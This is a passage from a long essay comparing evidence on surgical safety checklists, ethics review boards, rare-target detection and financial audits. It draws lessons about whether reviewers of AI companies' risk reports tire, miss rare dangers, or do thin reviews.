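In 2014, Urbach and colleagues could still write that no randomised trial had shown a benefit. Randomising individual patients is difficult because a team that has learned the checklist can't easily forget it for the next patient. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues instead randomised the order in which five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist, one at a time, three to four weeks apart. This design, called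 a stepped-wedge trial, allowed each specialty to serve as its own comparison, and an improvement that reached every specialty in the same month would not be mistaken for an effect of the checklist.

Complications fell from 19.9% of the 2,212 operations before the checklist to 11.5% of the 2,263 operations in which the team used all three parts of it. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that drop could be due to chance.

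The 11.5% figure excludes 820 operations after the rollout in which the team completed only part of the checklist or none of it. Some of those were probably harder cases. When Haugen and colleagues included them, complications still fell by 7.5 percentage points, so leaving them out did not create the result. Orthopaedic surgery also grew from 33% to 55% of operations, but the benefit remained after the researchers adjusted for the change in patient mix.

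However, five specialties are very few units to randomise, and the trial lasted only ten months. The surgeons and ward doctors who recorded complications must often have known whether their department had started using the checklist, although the researchers did not tell them which outcomes the trial measured. The trial is still better evidence than the other studies here that using the checklist prevents complications, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect on deaths.

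South Carolina tried to get the same benefit statewide by offering every hospital a voluntary twelve-step programme for introducing the checklist, run with Ariadne Labs, a health research centre in Boston. The fourteen hospitals that took part handled about 40% of the state's inpatient surgery, according to Becker's ASC's *WHO Surgical Safety Checklist reduces postsurgical deaths*. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) compared deaths within 30 days of surgery at these hospitals with deaths at the state's other hospitals.

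Between 2010 and 2013, the death rate fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at the 14 hospitals and rose from 3.5% to 3.71% at the other 44 (Mathias, 2017). The researchers put the difference at 22%. More than a quarter of the widening gap between the two groups came from the rise at the other hospitals. That part can be credited to the checklist only if the death rate at the 14 hospitals would also have risen without it.

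Healthcare IT News' *WHO checklist leads to fewer post-surgery deaths* notes that the two groups had similar trends before the programme, so this assumption is reasonable. But the hospitals chose whether to take part, and a hospital whose managers volunteer for a twelve-step safety programme and finish it is probably trying to improve in other ways too. The South Carolina hospitals that finished the programme did better, but it is unclear how much of this came from the checklist and how much from their willingness to improve.

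### What observers saw

Atul Gawande, the surgeon who helped develop the checklist, said of the South Carolina results that checklists won't save lives if teams treat them as "just ticking a box" (Medical Xpress, 2017). He may well be right, but supporters can also explain away any disappointing study by saying that the staff did not really use the checklist. Testing that explanation requires comparing the checklist records with what happened in the operating room.

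Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods (2013), in *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals*, observed surgical staff for 112 hours at two British hospitals and one in sub-Saharan Africa. They examined whether staff used the checklist at all, whether they completed every item, and whether they carried out the items as intended.

At the African hospital, nurses often filled in the form alone, without speaking to the rest of the team. The teams never introduced themselves, but the nurses always ticked the box for introductions. They also always recorded that someone had marked the place to operate on, although the hospital had no surgical markers. During one operation, an observer found that the nurse had recorded the specimen as correctly labelled while it was still inside the patient.

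Practice at the British hospitals was much better. Staff used the checklist in every operation the researchers watched, read the checks aloud and completed all the paperwork. But an inspector who saw only the forms would not have known that some people carried on with other tasks during the time-out, or that teams often rushed the sign-out or did the sign-in late, when the patient was already unconscious.

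Being observed also led staff to use the checklist more often. At the African hospital, they used it in only a few operations at the start of the observers' two-week visit and in every operation during the last two days. However, the forms did not become any more complete.

Aveling and colleagues found that some staff feared the checklist could get them into legal or professional trouble, which gave them a reason to make the record look clean. Anaesthetists knew they should monitor a patient's oxygen level, but there were too few monitors, and cancelling the operation could have been worse for the patient. Recording that a monitor was missing might have been useful if it had led someone to buy one, but an honest answer on the nurses' form would only have exposed them to blame.

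Canadian staff described a similar pressure. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists in eight provinces between January and August 2011, soon after Ontario began public reporting. Several said staff marked the checklist as complete when it was not. One surgeon in Ontario thought nurses were inclined to do this because otherwise "the manager will say how come this case went ahead". A nurse in this position has to report whether a surgeon took part, but usually has little power to make the surgeon do so.

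Only 17 of the 51 people interviewed worked in Ontario, and most of the 913 people invited declined or did not reply. The interviews can't show how often staff made false records, but they give reason to doubt Ontario's 98% figure. That weakens the claim that the province tested the checklist and found it useless. The interviews don't show that the checklist works, because nobody knows whether proper use would have saved more lives there.

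High completion figures can be accurate. Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues (2019), in *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist*, sent observers into operating rooms at the University Hospital of Basel three years after it introduced a version of the checklist. They watched 72 time-outs, and teams covered nearly every item in 96% to 100% of them. But teams carried out only 7 of the 32 observed sign-outs correctly. Usually the surgeon or a nurse had already left, or the anaesthetist was busy elsewhere. Some teams noticed the observers, so the figures for an ordinary day may be lower.

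The same people in the same hospital did one part of the checklist almost perfectly and mostly neglected another, so a general dislike of checklists can't explain the result. A more likely reason is that the surgeon isn't allowed to start operating before the time-out, while by the sign-out everyone needs to be elsewhere. Outside reviews of AI companies' risk reports are much like the sign-out, because most come after publication.

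*Implementation of safety checklists in surgery* (Gillespie and Marshall, 2015) reviewed 35 studies of how hospitals introduced checklists. Only two reported perfect compliance with any section or item. One of these, by Levy and colleagues, took its figures retrospectively from electronic medical records, which show what staff entered rather than what observers saw them do. Gagliardi and colleagues cite several other studies in which recorded use was significantly higher than observed use.

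### Complete lists and healthier patients

If a checklist works only when teams actually carry it out, patients should do better when the team completes all of it than when it completes part of it. A Dutch study by van Klei and colleagues (2012), as described by Urbach and colleagues, seems to confirm this. After one hospital made the checklist mandatory, teams fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Compared with patients before the rollout, patients had 77% lower odds of death if their team completed the whole checklist, 16% higher odds if it completed part of it (which could be chance), and 57% higher odds if it completed none of it.

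These figures are weaker evidence for insisting on every item than they appear, because teams are more likely to skip a checklist when a patient is bleeding heavily and there is no time. Such patients are more likely to die whether or not the team completes the checklist.

Suppose a hospital performs 9,000 planned operations, after which 1% of patients die, and 1,000 emergency operations, after which 10% die. Suppose also that the checklist has no effect on deaths. Teams complete it in 8,000 of the planned operations and 200 of the emergencies. Among these 8,200 patients, 100 die, or about 1.2%. Among the other 1,800 patients, 90 die, or 5%. A researcher who compared the two groups without adjusting for emergencies would conclude that completing the checklist cuts the death rate by about three-quarters.

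The Dutch results contain a sign of this problem. Neither the patients whose teams skipped the checklist nor the patients from before the rollout had the checklist used on them, yet those whose teams skipped it had clearly higher odds of death. Skipping a checklist can hardly be more dangerous than never having had one, so these patients were probably sicker. Urbach and colleagues also thought that this kind of selection explained much of the apparent harm from not completing the checklist.

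The distortion was small in the Norwegian trial. Complications fell by 8.4 percentage points when Haugen and colleagues counted only operations with complete checklists, and by 7.5 points when they counted every operation after the rollout. But teams in Norway also completed the checklist much more often. An AI company would face the same difficulty if it tried to show that its full reviews work by comparing fully reviewed models with ones it had rushed out, because it may have rushed the riskier models, or only those everyone already thought were safe.

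### Eight months in Addis Ababa

Most of these studies followed hospitals for a few months. People who repeat a procedure for years may come to follow it less carefully, and the clearest month-by-month record of such a decline comes from the plastic surgery department of Yekatit 12 Hospital in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia.

*Implementation of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in an Ethiopian Referral Hospital* (Bashford, Reshamwalla and colleagues, 2014) describes how a department carefully introduced the checklist. The department spent about four months discussing and adapting it. In April 2012, staff attended a day of teaching and role play, and for the next two weeks volunteers were on hand in the operating rooms to help. Reviewers later compared the checklists they could find with the operations under general anaesthetic recorded in the department's logbooks.

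| Month in 2012 | Operations | Dated checklists found | Share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| April (from the 24th) | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| May | 46 | 41 | 89% |
| June | 39 | 24 | 62% |
| July | 34 | 19 | 56% |
| August | 45 | 24 | 53% |
| September | 33 | 8 | 24% |
| October | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| November | 38 | 7 | 18% |

Use fell by almost a third in the first month after the peak and kept falling, apart from a partial recovery in October. Dislike of the checklist does not explain the decline. In a questionnaire after the first month, all 16 people who replied said it improved patient safety and that they would want a team to use it on them. The training and the daily help in the operating room had ended, although Bashford and colleagues note that volunteers and local leaders were still there as use declined.

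The figures probably exaggerate the decline. The table leaves out 46 undated checklists. Staff had asked for a form without a space for a date or signature because they feared being blamed if something went wrong. If all 46 belonged to the last three months, the share for those months would rise from 28% to 71%. Even under that extreme assumption, use would be below its level in May. Staff also said that they had put some checklists in patients' notes rather than the usual folder, and that the logbook counted some short operations for which they had agreed not to use a checklist. Both would make the figures too low, but they would explain the fall only if they became more common over time.

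The same department had done much better earlier in the year, so this decline is closer to evidence of compliance fatigue than a single low figure would be. But fatigue is only one possible cause. Bashford and colleagues mention that such hospitals sometimes run out of paper or even pens, and that people may stop making an effort once they think a problem is solved.

The items staff skipped suggest that they were also judging which ones were useful. They most often skipped the introductions, because they already knew each other. The second most skipped item was confirming the patient's name and the procedure. Surgeons treating burns often had to change the planned operation partway through, and staff did not want a record that contradicted what was done. That worry was reasonable, but the check they skipped also prevents surgeons from operating on the wrong person.

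The results for the May checklists also depended heavily on who checked them. The one-month review, by volunteers who had helped introduce the checklist, found forms for 38 of 46 operations and judged 32 of them complete. Two other people later reviewed what were apparently the same operations, and they found 41 forms but judged only 14 complete. They may have been stricter, since they required an entry for every item. But a manager who had seen only the first review would have thought the department started from a much higher standard than it did.

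Staff can also keep using a checklist in most operations but fully complete it less often. Sendlhofer, Mosbacher and colleagues (2015), in *Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist*, audited University Hospital Graz in Austria three times between February 2013 and June 2014. Staff used the checklist in 95%, then 92%, then 90% of operations. The share of those checklists with every item filled in fell from 82% to 61% and then to 53%.

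Part of the first drop may be due to a change in method. For the first audit, staff recalled how many checklists they had completed, which may have inflated the figure. For the other two, the hospital's quality department collected and counted the forms. The later fall from 61% to 53% is therefore not due to a change in method, but it is small enough to be chance. The more reliable finding is that nearly half of the checklists were incomplete at a hospital where a simple measure of use would have shown 90%. Ontario's public figures measured only use, as the share of operations in which a hospital said it had performed the checklist.

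In Addis Ababa, nobody outside the hospital published the checklist completion rates or punished the department for a low one, and the forms disappeared when people stopped using them. Ontario published every hospital's rate, and almost all stayed near 100%. Ontario's teams may have been more consistent, but publishing the rates may also have encouraged them to aim for a high rate rather than careful use of the checklist.

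### What kept checklists in use

Gillespie and Marshall examined why checklists last in some hospitals and fade in others. They used a realist synthesis, which looks across studies for the conditions under which something works rather than calculating an average effect. They concluded that a checklist is more likely to last when doctors lead its introduction and take part themselves. When hospitals left the job to nurses, staff followed the checklist less faithfully and tended to use it less over time. It also helped if staff could adapt the checklist to their own work and discuss how it was going.

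The evidence behind this advice is rather thin. No study followed use for more than a year, and many gave few details of how the hospital had introduced the checklist. The synthesis relied partly on what the original researchers thought had helped. Yekatit 12 Hospital also does not fit the advice well. The department's own leader ran the project, staff spent months adapting the form, and the volunteers told them the first results, yet use still collapsed. All three questionnaire respondents who identified themselves as nurses said they had not been able to give their opinion beforehand, so the consultation may have been less thorough than it looked.

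Adapting the checklist can also do harm. Removing an item about equipment that a hospital doesn't own is relatively harmless, but most of the people Gagliardi and colleagues interviewed said their hospital had changed the checklist considerably, often to fit existing habits. Some hospitals changed who had to be present, or moved checks out of the operating room, so the whole team might no longer meet to talk about the patient. Small hospitals were more likely to drop the introductions. Staff may well keep using a checklist for longer if it doesn't interrupt them, but it may work because it interrupts them.

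Gillespie and Marshall also cite a 2009 warning by Bosk and colleagues that a simple checklist will not by itself solve problems in how people work together. One of those colleagues, Peter Pronovost, had led what was then the most famous success of any medical checklist, a programme in Michigan's intensive care units to prevent infections from catheters in large veins. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes results showing that the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use 16 to 18 months after the start, long past the point at which use had faded in Addis Ababa. The programme compared units with their own past, so it shares a weakness with the first surgical study, but the fall was very large.

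Unlike surgical teams, intensive care staff could see whether their work was helping. A unit with ten catheters in use on an average day would have had about seven infections in three months at the old rate and about one at the new rate, a drop its nurses and doctors would notice. A typical Ontario hospital performed about 650 operations in three months. At the province's average death rates, it would have had between four and five deaths before the checklist and just over four afterwards, so its staff could not have told whether the checklist was helping.

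It is unclear whether penalties would have kept teams more careful. None of the 35 studies in Gillespie and Marshall's review reported a serious sanction, such as suspending someone for refusing to take part. Hospitals mostly relied on training and encouragement, and a few audited their staff or published results. Surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists depend on each other during an operation, so punishing one could easily damage the cooperation that the checklist is meant to improve. The nurses in Canada and Africa who made false records had faced much milder pressure than the threat of suspension.

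## Whether reviewers tire or reviews were thin from the start: ethics boards

When staff in Addis Ababa stopped using the surgical checklist, the decline was visible because the forms disappeared. An ethics committee's decline can be harder to see, because its members may go on meeting, voting and signing the minutes long after they have stopped reading the files closely. A committee that misses problems now may have missed just as many in its first year, so its failures are not necessarily due to fatigue.

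Critics have accused institutional review boards (IRBs), which vet American research on human subjects, both of tiring over time and of doing thin reviews from the start. A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. They judge whether a study's risks are reasonable given its likely benefits, and whether participants will understand what they are agreeing to. For decades, boards also had to re-review approved studies at least once a year, which makes them one of the oldest examples of recurring review.

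### Four causes that look like fatigue

A reviewer may approve a bad file because it came at the end of a long meeting, or because there were too many files to read that month. The reviewer may also have seen so many similar files that the details no longer stand out, or serious problems may be so rare that the reviewer no longer expects any. These causes should show up at different times and call for different remedies.

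| Cause | When care should fall | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Long sessions | Late in a meeting, with a recovery after a break | Shorter meetings |
| Heavy caseload | Whenever files per reviewer increase, even early in the day | More reviewers or fewer files |
| Habituation | As the same person goes through more cycles | New reviewers or more varied files |
| Rarity of real problems | When few files contain a serious fault | Meeting known faults more often |

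Rarity is the odd one out, because it can mislead a well-rested reviewer who has only one file to read.

A board may also have been careless from the start. Members who lack training or trust researchers too readily will miss problems from their first meeting, and rest or a lighter caseload would not help them much.

### A crowded agenda

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services warned in *Institutional Review Boards* (1998) that the effectiveness of ethics boards was in jeopardy. It described boards that "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise". Its inspectors had spoken to representatives of about 75 boards and visited six large academic medical centres. At those centres, the number of new studies to review had risen by an average of 42% in five years. Many boards had no more staff or money than before.

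A typical meeting at the six centres lasted about two and a half hours and covered 18 new studies, 9 expedited reviews, 43 amendments to existing studies and 21 reports of harm to subjects. That left about 100 seconds for each of the 91 items. If a board spent just one minute on each of the other 73 items, it had a little over four minutes for each new study.

Many boards did more work than their meetings show, because they assigned members to read each study beforehand and summarise it for the others. But some boards then discussed a study little or not at all unless one of those readers raised a concern, so only one or two people on a board of 15 could in practice be reviewing it.

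This looks like the effect of a heavy caseload, but the inspectors also found weaknesses that a lighter agenda would not have fixed. A 1995 survey of 172 university boards found that a quarter gave their members no training at all, and the vast majority gave less than four hours. Many boards lacked the scientific knowledge to judge the studies they reviewed. They also had little idea how well they were doing. When the inspectors asked officials why they thought their boards were successful, the officials almost always cited a lack of serious problems or complaints.

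The inspectors did not audit individual boards or claim that research was causing widespread harm. Reviews could plausibly have become less careful as caseloads grew and staffing stayed the same, but the inspectors had no measurements from earlier years to show this. In 1983, well before the increase in caseloads the inspectors described, a presidential commission had already questioned whether some boards' reviews were adequate.

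### Yearly reviews that changed little

The HHS Office of Inspector General published a separate report that year on continuing review, the repeated check on studies a board has already approved. At one meeting, the board approved several annual reviews in the last 15 minutes. At another, which lasted almost six hours, members were visibly hurrying to finish. One board member told the inspectors he looked through the summaries during the meeting to see whether a patient had died, and generally asked no questions if nobody had.

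Long meetings may have tired these members, but many also considered the annual reviews an unproductive repetition of the first review, so they might have rushed them even when rested. A board could find out by moving the annual reviews to the start of some meetings and counting the questions that members ask.

Reports of harm to subjects got a similarly weak response. One board was receiving about 200 a month, many from large trials running at other hospitals. An official at another board looked back at two meetings and found that members had reviewed 32 reports at one and 21 at the other without changing anything. Officials compared the task to looking for a needle in a haystack.

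Even an alert member could have learned little from these reports, because they seldom gave the number of patients in the trial. Three strokes among 50 patients would be alarming, while three among 10,000 elderly patients might be normal. Members who stopped reading such reports closely may have been tired, but they may also have noticed that reading them was pointless.

Federal officials had tried to improve continuing review in 1995 with a letter telling boards that it must be "substantive and meaningful". Boards paid more attention to annual reviews afterwards, but mostly to procedural requirements, such as finishing each review within a year of the last.

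In an earlier investigation of medical device trials, inspectors found reason for concern at 11 of the 20 sites they visited. Researchers had implanted a device in three times as many people as the board had approved, and had continued a study for six weeks after the board suspended it. Boards rarely visited research sites and relied on paperwork from the researchers themselves, so even a well-rested board that read every page might have missed these violations.

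Many members did not think finding them was their job. One told the inspectors that "we are not watchdogs", and others feared that policing researchers would destroy the trust between members and researchers. The resulting reviews were thin by design, which is a different problem from reviewers losing interest over the years.

The federal government later cut back the requirement. As Marywood University's *Continuing Review in the Revised Common Rule* explains, many studies approved since 21 January 2019 no longer need continuing review. These include low-risk studies that qualify for expedited review and studies with only data analysis or follow-up from ordinary medical care left. A board can still ask for a review if it sees a reason. At least once a year, East Tennessee State University continues to review riskier research and research that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates.

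Both universities still require researchers to file a yearly check-in for studies that no longer need a full review, but board members are free to spend their time on riskier studies. At East Tennessee State, the board's staff handle the check-ins. Dropping the full reviews seems sensible given how little they changed, but it would be a real improvement only if boards used the time saved to look harder at the riskier studies, for instance by visiting them.

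### Boards with few cases

If caseload were the main problem, boards with few studies should do much better. The inspector general, June Gibbs Brown, checked this in *Final Report on Low-Volume Institutional Review Boards* (1998), a short follow-up to the main report. She looked at 12 hospital boards that each reviewed fewer than 125 new studies a year. The median was 44, and one board reviewed only five.

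These boards had seen little growth in their caseloads, yet Brown found much the same weaknesses. They spent a small part of their meetings on continuing review and tended to ask fewer questions. Like busier boards, they approved more than 80% of continuing reviews as submitted. This suggests that lighter caseloads had not made the boards noticeably stricter, though it does not prove that the reviews were careless, since most of those studies may have been fine.

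Some of the experts whom Brown's team interviewed thought that board members who saw few studies did not develop what one official called a "perception of risk", a sense of how dangerous one study is compared with others. One consultant had watched a small board review a gene therapy study without addressing the controversial ethical issues she thought it raised. The board's members may not have known what to look for, even if they were alert and had plenty of time.

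The comparison is rough because the inspectors chose the 12 boards through personal references rather than at random. Many of these boards also had less than one full-time employee to run them, so even a small caseload could be heavy. Still, the findings count against the idea that having fewer files is enough to make a board review well.

### What boards discuss and what they leave out

Meeting length and approval rates are indirect evidence of how carefully a board works. In *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule*, Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012) studied what members said, using recordings of 20 meetings at 10 leading academic medical centres between November 2006 and July 2009. The meetings included 104 reviews.

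Federal rules list the criteria a study must meet. For each review, the researchers read the application to find the relevant criteria it did not adequately address, then checked whether the board raised them.

| Criterion that needed discussion | Reviews in which the board did not mention it |
|---|---|
| Fair selection of subjects | 31 of 52 (60%) |
| Whether the benefits justify the risks | 52 of 91 (57%) |
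| Monitoring data for signs of harm | 32 of 59 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 13 of 52 (25%) |
| Keeping risks to a minimum | 17 of 82 (21%) |
| Protecting vulnerable people | 7 of 55 (13%) |

The boards discussed informed consent in 102 of the 104 reviews, and asked questions or requested changes about it in 92. But in more than half the cases where the application left open whether the benefits justified the risks, the board did not discuss that question, which was perhaps the most important judgment it had to make. Members might have weighed the benefits and risks privately.

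Boards may favor consent forms because anyone at the table can improve them, while judging whether an experimental treatment is worth its risks takes knowledge and can start an argument. This is a likelier reason than general tiredness, since a tired board would presumably neglect the consent forms too. A 1996 government report had already found that some boards spent only one or two minutes on a review and often concentrated on the consent form.

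In Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Lidz described the boards' discussions as thoughtful and serious, but said that "they just sometimes don't cover everything". He suggested that boards could leave matters such as consent forms to their staff, under a clear policy, and spend more of their meetings on safety and risk.

An AI company's advisory group could easily develop the same habit, because every member can comment on the wording of a system card but only a few may be able to judge what a low test score means.

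### A fictitious study sent to three boards

The recordings show what boards discuss, but not whether they would stop a dangerous study. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested this directly. They invented a medical device, a company that made it and a researcher to run the trial, with a false CV and a counterfeit medical licence (Kutz, 2009, *Human Subjects Research*).

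The device was supposed to help women heal after surgery. It matched several of the FDA's published examples of significant-risk devices, and the study plan was deliberately vague. The investigators sent it to three independent boards, which are private and outside the institution doing the research. They chose boards that asked for relatively little initial paperwork.

The first board approved the study unanimously and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". It had accepted a false statement that the FDA had cleared the device, although a quick search of the agency's public database would have turned up no record of clearance. The plan mentioned animal tests, but the board never asked for the results. It did ask the company to rewrite the consent form at a fifth-grade reading level.

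The second board noticed the animal tests and asked for the results. Its manager later told the investigators she had worried about infection, and its staff called the plan "junk".

The third board asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions, and asked about the timing and location of the tests. It unanimously rejected the study. One member, who said he had 15 years of experience there, called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

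The investigators withdrew the study from both of these boards because they lacked the expertise to answer the boards' questions. The harshest remarks came from interviews after the undercover work had ended, so hindsight may have made them harsher. But both boards had asked for evidence during the review, before they knew about the test.

None of the three boards questioned the researcher's CV or licence. Staff at one of the boards that turned the study down also said the company had seemed more credible because it had an assurance number from HHS, which is a registered promise to follow the rules on human research. HHS had given the number to a fictitious company with a mailbox for an address. Three employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month and did not check whether the information was true, which made it harder for the board to review the study well.

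The investigators also set up a board of their own, which existed only as a website and a mailbox, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a request to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. The investigators declined the request and destroyed the documents, but they could have let the surgery begin at that clinic.

ProPublica's *Reports show weaknesses in oversight of clinical trials* identified the board that approved the study as Coast IRB, in Colorado. Coast later said it had trusted its members' professional credentials and had been "mistaken despite the best of intentions". It announced in April 2009 that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

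Three boards are too few to estimate how often boards fail, especially since the investigators picked ones with light paperwork. The test also doesn't show why Coast failed. Its members may have been overworked, may have lost interest over the years, or may never have asked for evidence. Coast also competed for paying customers and advertised the speed of its reviews, so its dependence on those customers could also explain the failure. But the 15-year veteran on the third board is a counterexample to the idea that long service always makes reviewers less careful.

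### Fewer boards, and faster ones

Recent reforms have mostly tried to reduce duplicated work. A large trial used to need approval from a board at every participating hospital. *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials*, an article in favour of a single board, describes board members as disillusioned by the growing time they spent on duplicate tasks that did little for patients. Since 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required a single board to review each multi-site study it funds.

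The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants to go further, reports that hospitals in one vaccine trial got approval in 81 days on average when they handed the review to a central board, compared with 121 days at the others. Some hospitals still carried out parts of their own review after agreeing to give it up. The institute also reports that independent boards' share of investigational drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021.

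Larger boards could help with the inexperience that Brown described, since a board that sees hundreds of similar trials should learn which ones are unusual. They also have heavier caseloads, and there may be no second board to catch a flaw they miss. If each board misses a certain flaw one time in three, three boards reviewing a trial independently will all miss it only about 4% of the time. But boards often share blind spots, as the false CV showed, so extra boards add less protection than this.

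The institute wants university researchers to be able to choose among boards, so that boards compete on speed, clarity and rigour. It describes slow reviews, including a 2.5-year wait for a study of existing tissue samples, and these are a real problem. But researchers can judge a board's speed much more easily than how well it protects their subjects, and the fictitious board attracted its one real application by promising speed.

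Nobody can say with much confidence which of these arrangements protects people best. Nesom, Petrof and Moore surveyed 55 board directors for *Operational Characteristics of Institutional Review Boards (IRBs) in the United States*, partly because little systematic research describes even the boards' basic features. A research group at the University of Pennsylvania notes that researchers have studied the burdens of ethics review well but its benefits very little, partly because it is hard to show that a board prevented a harm.

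Direct evidence on fatigue is even scarcer. None of the studies above followed the same reviewers over several years, or tested them when fresh and again when tired. They show that many reviews were thin, and give some good reasons why, but do not show that the reviewers had become worse at reviewing.

### Missing what rarely appears

Psychologists have much better experiments on how rarity affects what people miss, though most use pictures rather than written files. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

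This could happen in two ways. Searchers might become worse at telling a target from the background, as one would expect if they were bored or sleepy, or they might see just as well but want stronger evidence before they report a target. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such decisions, measures the first as a change in sensitivity and the second as a change in criterion.

Suppose a reviewer gives each file a danger score. Harmless files average 0 and dangerous ones average 2, and the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer who objects to anything above 1 will miss 16% of the dangerous files and wrongly object to 16% of the harmless ones. If the reviewer scores files just as well but raises the threshold to 1.5, misses nearly double to 31%, while false alarms fall to 7%.

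Among 1,000 files of which 10 are dangerous, the lower threshold produces about 157 false alarms and between one and two misses, while the higher one produces about 66 false alarms and three misses. The higher threshold looks better if all errors count equally, because it produces fewer in total, but a hospital or an AI company may care far more about a missed danger than about a false alarm.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see which explanation fits. When targets became rare, searchers raised their threshold for reporting one by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to distinguish targets changed by only 0.13, which could be chance. The results did not differ reliably between novices and professionals.

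The true shift is probably smaller, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign that researchers left weaker results unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could also get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons, though the direction was very consistent.

Haste also causes some misses. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that they can avoid many of the resulting misses if they are able to correct themselves. A review board that waits a day before its final vote might benefit in the same way, although nobody seems to have tried this with ethics reviews. Later researchers have found the tendency to miss rare targets harder to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it stubborn and lists trained radiologists and airport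 screeners among the people it affects.

Reviewers who reliably catch common faults may still miss the rare one that matters most, and a good average detection rate can hide this. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport security game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

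The problem also occurs outside games. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers.

Rarity can also make people stricter. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and others in which people sorted items into categories without learning whether they were right. As one category became rare, they began to include borderline items in it they would previously have left out. An ethics board that rarely sees a dangerous study might start objecting to harmless ones. The Institute for Progress points out that HHS acknowledged in 2011 that some boards tend to overestimate risks, although this may have other causes.

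Feedback seems to account for much of the shift in people's threshold for calling something harmful. People who learn after every decision whether they were right soon discover that almost everything is harmless, and they raise their threshold. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that gave this feedback than in studies that gave none.

### The cause that best fits an AI review group

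An AI company's advisory group sees few cases, and serious findings are fairly rare, so caseload is a less obvious problem for it than for a hospital board with 91 items on its agenda. But each case is long, which makes the number of cases a poor measure of the work. Seven reports as long as Anthropic's last one would come to about 1,300 pages a year, which is manageable for a full-time reviewer but a lot for an executive with another job.

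Long sessions could matter if members read the whole file the night before a meeting, but a company can fix this by sending the file earlier. Habituation is more likely among the staff who repeat the same tests at every release. Members of the advisory group see too few models to work by reflex, although they may well start skimming passages they recognise from the last file.

Rarity combined with inexperience fits better. If one model in 20 has a serious danger that shows up only faintly in tests, a group that reviews seven models a year has a 49% chance of seeing no such model in its first two years. Its members would have no example to compare the next file with, much like the small hospital boards that never developed a sense of risk. They would have to base their expectations on colleagues, earlier reports and a launch schedule planned around approval.

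The picture experiments do not apply directly to AI reviews. Searchers in a laboratory make many quick decisions and often learn the answer immediately. AI reviewers get so little feedback that they might not become more lenient.

However, the feedback they do get reveals false alarms much sooner than misses. If a group delays a launch over a danger that turns out not to exist, everyone at the company soon knows about the delay, but if it approves a model with a hidden danger, nothing may happen for months. This difference gives reviewers a reason to raise their threshold for objecting, even if they are rested and sincere.

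People who read individual transcripts or security alerts are more like the laboratory searchers. Anthropic's July 2026 scan found about one incident for every 47,000 transcripts, far rarer than the targets in most experiments. A person checking transcripts with so few incidents could easily stop expecting to find any.

Anthropic's longer interval between evaluations may give its testers more time, but it does not give reviewers more experience of serious problems. Seeded faults might, if a company used them regularly. A company could also use an old file with a known problem to test whether its reviewers have become worse at finding problems. If experienced members miss the problem and equally qualified newcomers catch it, the company could reasonably suspect habituation. If both miss it, the company should examine its training and the evidence in the file before it considers fatigue.

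## Whether outside checks find what insiders miss: financial and pollution audits

It is easier to measure what reviewers miss in accounting and pollution control than in research ethics. Companies sometimes have to correct accounts that an auditor approved, and an inspector can take a second sample from the same chimney. Researchers have used such evidence to estimate how often outside checkers miss or hide a problem, and to test whether they become more accurate when someone other than the company being checked chooses and pays them.

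### How a SOX 404 review works

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 covers controls, the routines that keep a company's accounts accurate. For example, a company may forbid the employee who adds a supplier to the payment system from approving payments to that supplier.

Each year, managers write down the controls that matter for the accounts and test whether staff follow them, perhaps by checking 25 payments for a second signature. They then judge how serious any failures are. One missing signature may be trivial, but a company with nobody qualified to value its contracts probably has a material weakness. If a material weakness remains on the last day of the financial year, management has to disclose it in the annual report and cannot call the controls effective. A company that finds a problem early therefore has a good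 reason to fix it before the year ends.

At larger companies, the outside auditor who checks the accounts also tests the controls and publishes an opinion on them. This is called auditor attestation, and section 404(b) requires it. Many smaller companies are exempt. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted those with a public float (the value of the shares that outsiders hold) below $75 million, according to GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013). Some newly listed companies have a five-year exemption, according to freewritings.law (2018). In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, also exempted most companies with annual revenue below $100 million. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019) examines this change. Exempt companies generally still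 have to assess their own controls.

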